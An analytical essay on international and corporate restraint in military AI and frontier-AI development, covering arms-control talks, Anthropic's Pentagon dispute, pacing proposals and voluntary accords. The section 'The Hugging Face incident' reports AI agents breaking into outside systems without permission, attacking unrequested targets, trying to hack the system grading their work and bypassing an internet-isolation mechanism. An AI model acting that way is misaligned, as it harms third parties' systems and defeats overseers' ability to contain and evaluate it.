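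China's position depends heavily on how it defines autonomous weapons. In 2018 it said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. An army could avoid such a ban by fitting an off switch. China can therefore support a ban in principle without giving up many of the weapons it is likely to want.

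India voted against the 2023 resolution and has called a binding treaty premature, but it was not among the five opponents in 2026. It is more exposed than its public arguments suggest, because it has armed rivals in both China and Pakistan. Pakistan wants a treaty and told the review conference that the decision would make or break the CCW's credibility. As the weaker party, it may expect to lose an arms race with India and so have more to gain from mutual restraint.

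The seven states that proposed negotiations argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. None of the seven borders a hostile great power, so they would lose relatively little if others broke a treaty. Norway is a better test because it borders Russia, and it too called for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions.

Campaign groups give different reasons. Human Rights Watch warns of mistaken targets and of attacks for which nobody can be held responsible. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on systems that target people and fears that armies will set the rules through practice while diplomats talk. Neither group has to defend a country, so they risk less by recommending restraint, but this does not make them wrong about the danger to civilians.

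### A Coruña and the prisoner's dilemma

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration on the day. The United States and China did not. The declaration was non-binding, which should have made it easier to sign, because a state can abandon such a commitment as soon as a rival cheats. It contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest document in Seoul in 2024.

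The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves compared with their adversaries. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* treats this as the main obstacle. But the Netherlands signed, and so did Ukraine, which is at war. Delegates told Dawn that uncertainty about relations between the United States and its European allies also explained some of the hesitation.

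The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later listed 45 endorsers. China, India, Israel and the United States are not among them. Neither is Russia, which Just Security (2026) says the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Poland and the three Baltic states, which have all left the mine ban, are also absent. Their absence fits the idea that frightened states avoid limits, but absence from the list is poor evidence of fear. Finland and South Korea, each with a dangerous neighbour, endorsed the declaration, while Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, three of the seven countries that later proposed treaty negotiations, did not.

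China's delegation told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not join an AI arms race, though it would keep bringing AI into its armed forces. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an explanation by Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, not a government spokesman. Jin thought both powers worried that adversaries would break commitments nobody could verify. He also thought the United States wanted to protect its lead and China wanted room to catch up. If he is right, each country feared what the other would do and also expected to gain from continuing to race.

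### An understanding without a text

Trump and Xi discussed the subject directly when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

The missing text makes it hard to know what either leader promised. A person could be "involved" by approving each target, choosing an area for a drone to search, or just ordering the attack. Each government could probably claim it already complied, since Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without banning autonomous weapons. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement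 in its written account. That promise was also much narrower, and it was easy to make because neither country wanted a computer to start a nuclear war.

The Shenzhen understanding could still be a useful start if, for instance, officers from both sides went on to discuss which decisions need a person. Until then, it gives neither army a reason to change its weapons or trust the other's.

### Why armies loosen human control

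The war in Ukraine shows why such promises are hard to keep in battle. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes AI-assisted drones that both sides have used for surveillance, targeting and attack. Most of these systems are not fully autonomous. Newswav reports that ground robots have remained under human control. Activists quoted by ABC News say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but have not spread widely.

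Jamming is a strong reason to give software more control. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, using video from its camera. Near the front, enemy jamming may block the signal in the last seconds of flight. Some drones therefore let the pilot mark a target on the screen. Software then tracks the target in the video and completes the attack without the radio link. A person has still selected the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but it would be if the software could choose another target after losing the first.

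The temptation is easy to see with some invented numbers. Suppose an army sends 100 drones and jamming cuts the link on half the flights. Pilots hit the target on 40% of the flights where the link holds, which gives 20 hits. If software takes over the other 50 drones and hits with only 30% of them, the total rises to 35. An army that refuses this help needs 75% more drones to do the same damage. (Both sides have also used drones that trail a thin optical cable, which cannot be jammed. The cable limits range and can snag, but it lets an army resist jamming without giving up human control.)

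Speed creates a different pressure, mainly on defenders. If 60 drones arrive over two minutes and an operator needs ten seconds to check each one, one operator can check 12. The defenders need five operators, or they must let some drones through, approve whole groups at once, or allow the software to fire by itself. Navies accepted automatic firing decades ago for guns that shoot down missiles. It is less troubling at sea than above a town, because an object flying at a warship at high speed is rarely civilian.

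Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports a warning from participants in UN talks that faster combat leaves less time for informed human judgment. When one army speeds up, its opponent has a reason to remove a human check. Each such step is small and reversible, so an army can end up with an autonomous weapon without any commander deciding to build one. Following a rule that requires a human in every decision therefore puts an army at the greatest disadvantage when the fighting is worst.

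### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also refuse to let an army use their technology for certain purposes. Anthropic tried this in early 2026, when it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and its Claude models were already running on classified networks. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for contracts that permitted any lawful use in a memo on speeding up military AI.

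Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but that the weapons might one day prove necessary for defence and that the company had offered to help make them more reliable. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. That is a reasonable concern for a commander who depends on the software, although it leaves open whether the law is strict enough.

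On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the deal respected similar limits, but it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, so the limits depended more on existing law and policy than on a supplier's veto.

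Anthropic sued in March and told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. After these rulings, Anthropic could keep working with other agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts.

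This is a clear but unusual case of lone restraint. The government acted as an enforcer but punished the company that held back, which lowered S and warned other suppliers that they might be punished for refusing too. The refusal also did little to restrain the armed forces once a competitor was ready to replace the company. A supplier can deny the armed forces a capability only if every other capable supplier also refuses, or if replacing the supplier takes long enough for the delay to matter.

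Anthropic's stand still had some effect. It turned a contract clause into a public argument, and OpenAI felt the need to say that it had limits of its own. The case is evidence that a company can afford to refuse part of a customer's business, but not that refusing will stop the customer from getting the same thing elsewhere.

### Could a ban work without the main military powers?

After the review conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Campaigners argued the same in 2021, and Fortune (2021) reported the view that failure in Geneva might lead to something more effective. Willing states could write their own treaty, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or use the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. China, Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

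Supporters can point to the conduct of countries that never joined those treaties. The United States did not sign the Mine Ban Treaty, yet it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and in 2014 it restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, ended production, citing the political climate as well as falling orders. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons might lead banks and engineers to avoid the companies that make them, and treaty members to refuse to buy or host them.

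Sceptics can cite the same examples. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the mine ban treaty. It lifted its restriction on using them in 2020, restored it in 2022 and gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, a year after it began sending cluster munitions. States outside the treaties followed the norm while doing so was easy and departed from it when they thought a war required it, and some members have now left the mine ban as well.

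Autonomous weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than landmines. A landmine can be identified from its remains, but a government accused of an autonomous strike could say that a person had pressed the button. A ban that the main powers did not join would therefore probably limit exports, investment and open boasting more than it would change what an army does when its drones are being jammed.

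The opponents' behaviour suggests they expect even this limited pressure to matter. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. Russia instead fought over a single verb until 3:30 in the morning. It may have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of refusing a finished treaty, or to keep its suppliers and partners from joining one.

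Treaty supporters must now decide whether to wait until 2028 or leave the current talks. If they wait, the major military powers stay in the negotiations, but each keeps a veto, and armies become used to weapons that diplomats have not yet defined. Supporters can write stricter rules sooner by leaving, but those rules would apply mostly to countries with the least to give up.

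## Frontier AI: attempts at restraint by companies and governments

Many of the calls for strict rules in the talks on autonomous weapons come from states with little to give up, whereas some of the calls for strict rules on frontier AI come from leading companies. Comparing what those companies do alone with what they will do only if others join them helps show how far the risk of losing ground to competitors limits restraint.

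### From a promise to a condition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Signing had little downside for him, because it did not commit him to stop while others carried on.

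Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares slowing down to study their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In other words, he thinks C was low, because safety researchers would have had little use for the extra months even if everybody had stopped.

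In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were racing ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone. Anthropic kept a weaker promise, to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

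Kaplan's explanation contains two separate reasons. The first is exposure, meaning that a company that stops alone may lose customers, staff and influence. The second is that stopping may not prevent a disaster, because its rivals carry on. Money could compensate the company for lost business, but stopping could help prevent a disaster only if its rivals also held back.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development. Lawfare quotes the company as expecting to slow down or pause for a while if its rivals "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. A party in an assurance game would behave this way. How much Anthropic has promised depends on which developers count as near the frontier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than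 six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that counts as near the frontier, Anthropic would slow down only if Chinese companies did too.

Employees of AI companies published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. They called on governments to pace frontier AI development to give alignment research time to catch up, but did not call for a permanent halt. Because they asked governments to act, their proposal did not require any signatory's employer to slow down before its competitors.

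*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* responds cautiously to the letter. It accepts that AI is moving quickly towards doing all the work of AI research, but considers it less clear how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It recommends that governments first specify the thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to change course only if a company crosses one. It also warns that a political backlash could otherwise produce badly designed measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Waiting for a threshold avoids slowing down too early, but governments need to know what is happening inside each company to tell when it has reached one.

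### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading their work. OpenAI later disclosed that the model had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models also entered outside systems without permission. Meta reported an incident too.

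OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training, but this is weak evidence that either would make sacrifices for an agreement. A company whose agents have broken into other people's computers has its own reasons to pause and fix the agents, including the risk of lawsuits and lost customers if it happens again.

The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if its own agents had caused it. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If rivals shared this estimate, they would expect to gain less from racing, and T and R would both fall.

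The US government preferred voluntary measures, and in early August a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a voluntary framework. Officials kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Secrecy may make it easier for companies to share sensitive information with the government, but it does little to build trust among competitors, because a company that has not seen the rules cannot judge whether its rivals are keeping them.

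### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei proposed three steps for slowing the growth of AI's abilities without halting it:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators to check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

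Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others to do the same. The evaluators may learn some of its secrets, but it can still train models as fast as before. A company that was alone in limiting its rate of progress would lose much more, and Amodei proposed that companies adopt such limits together.

Parekh (2026), in an investor's newsletter called *AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to the plan within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips used for training, so a slowdown could cost it sales even if every AI company took part. The other leaders had less to lose by agreeing in public, because the expensive parts of the plan would apply to them only if they applied to everyone.

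### What Anthropic did next

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators had since begun work at Anthropic. The company has also taken several steps that go further.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is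 now moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety researchers can use it immediately. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

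The length of the wait matters because researchers lose time in proportion to it. Suppose each new model lets them work 20% faster than the old one did. During a 14-day wait, they do work that would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so they lose a little over two days. They lose ten days in a 60-day wait and 15 in a 90-day wait. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 7, 30 and 45 days in the same three waits.

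| Measure | Cost to a company that acts alone | Anthropic's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | Doing it alone |
| 14-day wait | Probably days for each new model | Doing it alone, as an experiment |
| Moving staff to safety and security | Slower work on capabilities | Doing it alone |
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Much of a typical lead over American rivals | Doing it alone, for a limited time |
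| 60- to 90-day wait | Perhaps weeks for each new model | Wants a law covering all frontier companies |
| Broad slowdown or temporary pause | Possibly the whole lead | Expects to join if other frontier developers verifiably do |

Anthropic has mostly acted alone where its exposure is low and asked for company where it is high. The six-week delay is the most important departure from this pattern. Amodei calls it "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a 13-week lead and its rivals kept going, one such delay would cut the lead to seven weeks and a second would cut it to one. After a third it would be five weeks behind. A leader can therefore afford an occasional delay, but not a habit of delaying while its rivals race. (Its researchers can do other useful work in the meantime, so the real loss may be smaller.)

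The pattern has another possible explanation besides exposure. A law would slow every company, so it would reduce the danger more than a long wait by Anthropic alone. Even a company that risked nothing by acting first might therefore prefer a law. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if Anthropic gained a much larger lead. If exposure explains its reluctance to wait alone, it should then be willing to wait longer.

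### How costly was the delay?

Restraint that costs a company money is more convincing than an open letter, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay cost. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public less than two weeks before it announced the delay. On the day of the announcement, its share price rose 15.9%, according to ABC News. Investors may have seen little danger in a six-week delay, or they may have valued the company's reputation for caution.

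The share price is not conclusive evidence, because other news may have affected it. Nolan reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Some experts thought the claims overblown, but investors who believed them would have had another reason to buy.

Amodei argues that restraint may benefit the company that practises it. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies then often become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. If he is right, a responsible company gains recruits and goodwill that partly make up for the speed it loses, which raises S. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in the lead.

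Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also leads the race to superintelligence, so rivals may copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers even its best practices woefully inadequate, and adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Job candidates may also praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

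Others in the safety community have gone further. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI had helped with much of the improvement. At that pace, the company would still be moving much faster than before even if it waited six weeks.

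There is little sign yet that others have matched the delay. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Companies had not yet had time to respond to the delay, so their actions during the winter will be a better test.

### Restraint that a government can enforce

Companies that all want to slow down risk antitrust liability if they agree to do so. An agreement between competitors to limit output looks like a cartel, and American antitrust law lets injured customers sue for three times their losses. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause the most acute form of this problem. The legal risk lowers C and could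 prevent a pause that every company would prefer to racing.

The suspicion behind the law is reasonable, because companies that agreed to release new models more slowly would also be competing less. Amodei describes coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing "commercial advantage". A narrow exemption for safety tests and supervised pauses would be less risky than general permission for companies to plan the market together.

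Legislation would avoid the need for a private deal and leave each company less exposed to domestic rivals, since all of them would have to obey. Amodei wants a federal law with five parts: risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and limits on models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's release or further training.

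The power to keep a model off the market may matter more than fines. Suppose a company could earn an extra $5 billion by skipping the waiting period, and would keep the money even if caught. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine would have to exceed $10 billion to deter the company. A regulator that could keep the resulting model off the market would remove much of the gain directly. It would still have to catch companies that hid violations by using a model only for their own research.

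Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone gives companies too little incentive, partly because a disaster could cost far more than a company is worth. Both also want states to remain free to pass stricter laws on frontier safety. Some politicians and companies want federal rules to override state ones, which would simplify compliance but could leave companies with no rules stricter than a weak federal law.

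Critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning getting the government to write rules that favour an established company over the public or its competitors. The law Amodei proposes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a challenger would have to bear the costs of compliance when it reached the frontier, just as it began to threaten the leaders. Limits on speed could also help preserve the leaders' current ranking. These effects are a reason to let an independent regulator set the thresholds, but they do not show that the danger is imaginary.

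### The White House Accord

The companies accepted much less on 29 September, when the leaders of six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that frontier developers should have four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to do the same, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

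None of this limits how fast a company can develop AI. Deutscher notes that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. The accord therefore exposed them to little risk, which helps explain why Huang, who had opposed the September plan, could sign alongside Amodei.

The accord imposes no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company broke its promises, rivals would probably learn of it only if the company, its auditor or an employee disclosed the breach. They could then do little except complain or abandon their own promises. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

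Self-policing has advantages because companies know their systems better than officials do and can change their practices faster than Congress can amend a law. But on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's agents started breaking into other organisations' computers. An internal team cannot protect anyone if its superiors ignore it. The outside auditor and the board committee could help if they are willing to confront the company that employs them.

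The accord allows for later legislation. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, the government could inspect American companies and punish those that ignored them, but it could not do the same to companies in China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

A law can protect American companies from one another, but it may expose the country to a foreign rival if it slows them all. Amodei therefore combines his proposals with tighter export controls on China, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In a paper on how the rivalry might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering their advantage. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, which discusses an essay he wrote in June, he treats cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies.

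Export controls make an American slowdown safer for the United States by making it harder for China to catch up. They also make a slowdown look less like restraint to China, where the experts quoted in *Global Times* already suspected containment. If China agreed to develop AI no faster than the United States, it would be agreeing to stay behind.

Chinese officials have shown concern about the technology itself. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment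 called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

The *Qiushi* essay may be better evidence of Beijing's views than a speech at a summit, because the journal's main readers are party officials. If Chinese leaders believe that AI could threaten everyone, they have a reason to prefer mutual restraint to a race. They also have reasons to keep developing AI, because China wants its economic and military benefits and does not want to depend on American technology or goodwill. Even if they fear losing control of AI, they may fear defeat by the United States more.

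The two governments have so far agreed mainly to talk. Around Xi's state visit to the United States in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Amodei has welcomed both. If a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a quick call could help persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Such a channel reduces the risk of a mistaken response without requiring either side to give up any capability. But if one government kept an incident secret, the other might learn of it only through its own intelligence or from the damage.

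Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account, China called for AI to remain "always under human control". The reported understanding on military decisions went somewhat further but also had no published text. Neither side announced a limit on training, an exchange of inspectors or a consequence for breaking the understanding. It may lead to an agreement, but it does not yet give either government a reason to slow down.

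### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing done "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

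Shared alerts could be useful, because one developer may discover a fault that also affects the others' models. As a restraint on racing, however, the Paris Call has the same weakness as a treaty among small countries, because its promises do not cover several of the strongest developers or either of the leading governments. A signatory could also skip a test and say that it had not been appropriate, so it would be difficult to establish that it had broken its promise.

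| Arrangement | Who made the commitment | What they promised | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own measures | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators, a trial 14-day wait and a six-week delay | Evaluators, employees or the company's own statements |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Auditors, employees or a visible accident |
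| US–China dialogue and channel | Two governments | To discuss AI and communicate about incidents | Intelligence or visible damage |
| Shenzhen talks | Two leaders | General support for guardrails and human control | No agreed way, and no clear standard |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Testing where appropriate and shared alerts | Unreported incidents that later become public |

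None of these arrangements includes a penalty for breaking it. An American company that broke a public promise might still face lawsuits from investors or customers, and Congress could legislate penalties. No court or legislature can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, so each country would have to rely on its own power to retaliate and on the other's wish to preserve the agreement.

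### Acting at home before a treaty

Because an enforceable treaty looks distant, some people want the United States to begin by restraining its own companies. *America First* asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development alone. It argues that no other country can produce a frontier model, and that global coordination is necessary only if China would otherwise overtake the United States. Mowshowitz also thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to restrain China.

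Voluntary measures can start sooner than a law. Anthropic did not need permission from the US or Chinese government to give evaluators access or delay a training run. Such measures also let companies find out what works before lawmakers require it. They are most useful for safeguards that barely slow development. For a long delay, a company would have to trust its competitors to delay too, so a national law is a much stronger foundation.

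Whether a national speed limit is safe depends on the size of the lead and on how much each new model helps to build the next. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait sets research back ten days if a new model speeds it up by 20%. If China did not slow down, a six-month lead would be gone after 18 such models. If each new model doubled the speed of research, each wait would set it back 30 days and the lead would be gone after six models. In Gan's model, a rule that kept the leader's researchers on older AI models also raised the combined risk while the follower kept racing.

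The United States can therefore introduce a modest waiting period at little risk while people still do much of the research on AI. As AI takes over more of that research, the waiting period will become a more useful safeguard, and the United States will increasingly need China to observe one too.
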